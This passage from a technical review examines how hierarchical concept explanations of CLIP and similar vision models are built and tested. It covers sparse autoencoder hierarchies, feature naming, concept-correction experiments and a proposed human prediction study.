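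The researchers built most of the hierarchies afterwards from the activations. One feature became the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the other was, with stronger activations counting more. The links therefore pass the child-parent test almost by definition. When the researchers linked features by a different similarity measure, the parent was present much less often. It is more informative to test properties that the 90% rule doesn't guarantee, such as whether parents are more general than their children.

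They judged generality by how similar a feature's images are to each other, since images of dogs vary more than images of beagles. They checked this measure on the known ImageNet hierarchy, and the parent was more general in 94% of links. Even a standard autoencoder had many sensible groups by this measure, and about a third of its features had a place in the hierarchy. But nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the same vector with several numbers of features. On CLIP, 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features were at the third level or below.

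Forcing a hierarchy on the autoencoder was less successful, because the resulting hierarchy can be perfectly consistent but meaningless. One type, H-SAE, gives each of 361 parent features exactly 16 children. Parents and children were active together as intended, but the parent was almost never the more general of the two, though it would be half the time if the links were random. Many of the children had no recognisable meaning.

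The "beagle without dog" problem also reappears. Activating both features makes the code less sparse, so the "dog" feature may stay off for beagles once the "beagle" feature covers them, which is called absorption. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which both features are active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. They found a substantial number of groups with this pattern in every type of autoencoder. As in matching pursuit, a parent can therefore be missing because of the pressure for sparsity, even if the underlying model organizes dog concepts sensibly.

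The main trends were the same for CLIP, DINOv2 (trained only on images) and Gemma-4 (a multimodal language model). This suggests that the difficulties come mainly from the autoencoders' training rather than the encoder. Language still affects individual groups, though. In CLIP, one parent covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because of the word "pool". This is the same problem as with "crane", but in features that come from images. An ontology would separate the two senses, but an explanation that did so would hide a connection that CLIP makes.

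### How the features get their names

Features from an autoencoder have no names, so an explanation needs another step to name them. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) introduced the Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP that did best in the comparison above in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They call it hierarchical because the 64 strongest features are among the 128 strongest, and so on. They tested this by adding features in order of strength and checking that the reconstruction improved. An autoencoder could pass that test even if "beagle" were stronger than "dog", so passing it is little evidence that the features are ordered from broader to narrower concepts.

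To name a feature, they compare its direction with CLIP's text vectors for words that are common in web captions. The closest word becomes the name if it passes three checks:

- Its similarity to the feature is above 0.42.
- It is more than twice as similar as the second-closest word.
- No other feature has a better claim to it.

Of the 6,144 features in one version, 1,136 passed the similarity check and 1,429 passed the check against the second word, but only 140 (about 2%) passed every check. The researchers also looked through the best-matching words by hand. For the "smile" feature, the images and captions that activated it most strongly showed or mentioned smiles.

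The features that fail this test may still be meaningful. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a feature that represents blue perfectly can fail because its second-closest word matches almost as well as the closest. Broad concepts cause a related problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that "mammal" may match both a cat feature and a dog feature. WordNet could help with both problems. Averaging the synonyms in a synset would keep them from counting as separate matches, and the hierarchy would show when the best matches are a concept and its parent. This would use the ontology to label features without changing them, so the labels could still be inconsistent with it.

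### Changing a concept

If an explanation is faithful, changing a concept should change the prediction in the expected way. Uyterlinde and colleagues simulated corrections on misclassified images by lowering the activation of a concept that contributed to the error but was absent from the image. Their method corrected 19% more predictions than the cosine-based model. Lowering the activations of random concepts had hardly any effect.

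The class score in a bottleneck model is a weighted sum of the activations, so lowering an important activation must change the score. The experiment shows that the names and weights are useful for corrections, but it doesn't test whether CLIP or HyCoCLIP would use the same concepts without the bottleneck.

The method also lowers every concept it considers a descendant of the corrected one. To count as a descendant, a concept must fall within a maximum angle, which is a multiple of the parent cone's ω. The multiple grows with the length of the parent's vector, following a line fitted to 4,504 WordNet pairs. Cones narrow as vectors get longer, but with the published constants the growing multiple almost exactly cancels this, so the limit stays between about 104° and 108° for parent vectors between 0.27 and 0.50 long. Because this limit is wider than a right angle, the rule can include concepts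 that lie to the side of the parent instead of further out.

In one of the paper's examples, the model mistook a locker room for a server room. Lowering "electrical equipment" also lowered "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", which corrected the prediction. But technical equipment is the broader category, so the method had treated a parent as a child. The correction worked despite this error, so a successful correction doesn't confirm that the hierarchy is right.

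Using WordNet for the descendants instead did not measurably improve the cosine-based model. Only 101 of the 613 CIFAR-100 concepts and 618 of the 1,935 SUN397 concepts appear in WordNet, and none of the most influential concepts had children there. GPT-3's phrases are often too specific for a dictionary, which limits how far an ontology can organise them.

An autoencoder lets one change a feature and convert the result back into a CLIP vector, so the test can be applied to any classifier that uses CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities. For a photograph of a woman, strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards female. This is better evidence that the classifier responds to these directions, because the autoencoder doesn't determine the classifier's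 weights.

Large changes to a feature's activation can produce vectors unlike those of any real image. In a search for similar pictures, the researchers raised the "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30, which brought up a German police car. In the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, activations above 15 occurred only 21 times. Researchers could test a hierarchy the same way if they kept the changes within the normal range. Strengthening "beagle" should make the vector more similar to "dog" than to "cat" without a rule that adjusts "dog" separately.

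### Whether people can predict the model

None of these experiments asked people to predict what a model would do. HCEP is scored by comparing its paths with a given hierarchy, HypCBM's corrections are simulated, and the autoencoder metrics use image similarity instead of human judgement. Grandien and colleagues mention one user study of feature graphs, by Wittenmayer and colleagues, and recommend human inspection alongside their metrics.

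The closest evidence is a survey by Wan and colleagues, in which people tended to trust a decision tree more than an equally accurate network. A path such as "animal, dog, beagle" could be just as persuasive, since it looks orderly even when the model is wrong.

A useful study would show people an image and an explanation and ask which class the model chose. The explanation would have to omit the last concept, which would give away the answer. The study would also have to include many images the model misclassified, because otherwise people could ignore the explanation and name what they see. Some participants would get the path from HCEP, others an unordered list of concepts from matching pursuit, and others the correct WordNet path for the image, regardless of which class the model chose. If the WordNet group predicted the model's choices as well as the HCEP group, the HCEP explanations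 would be giving people information about the ontology rather than the model.
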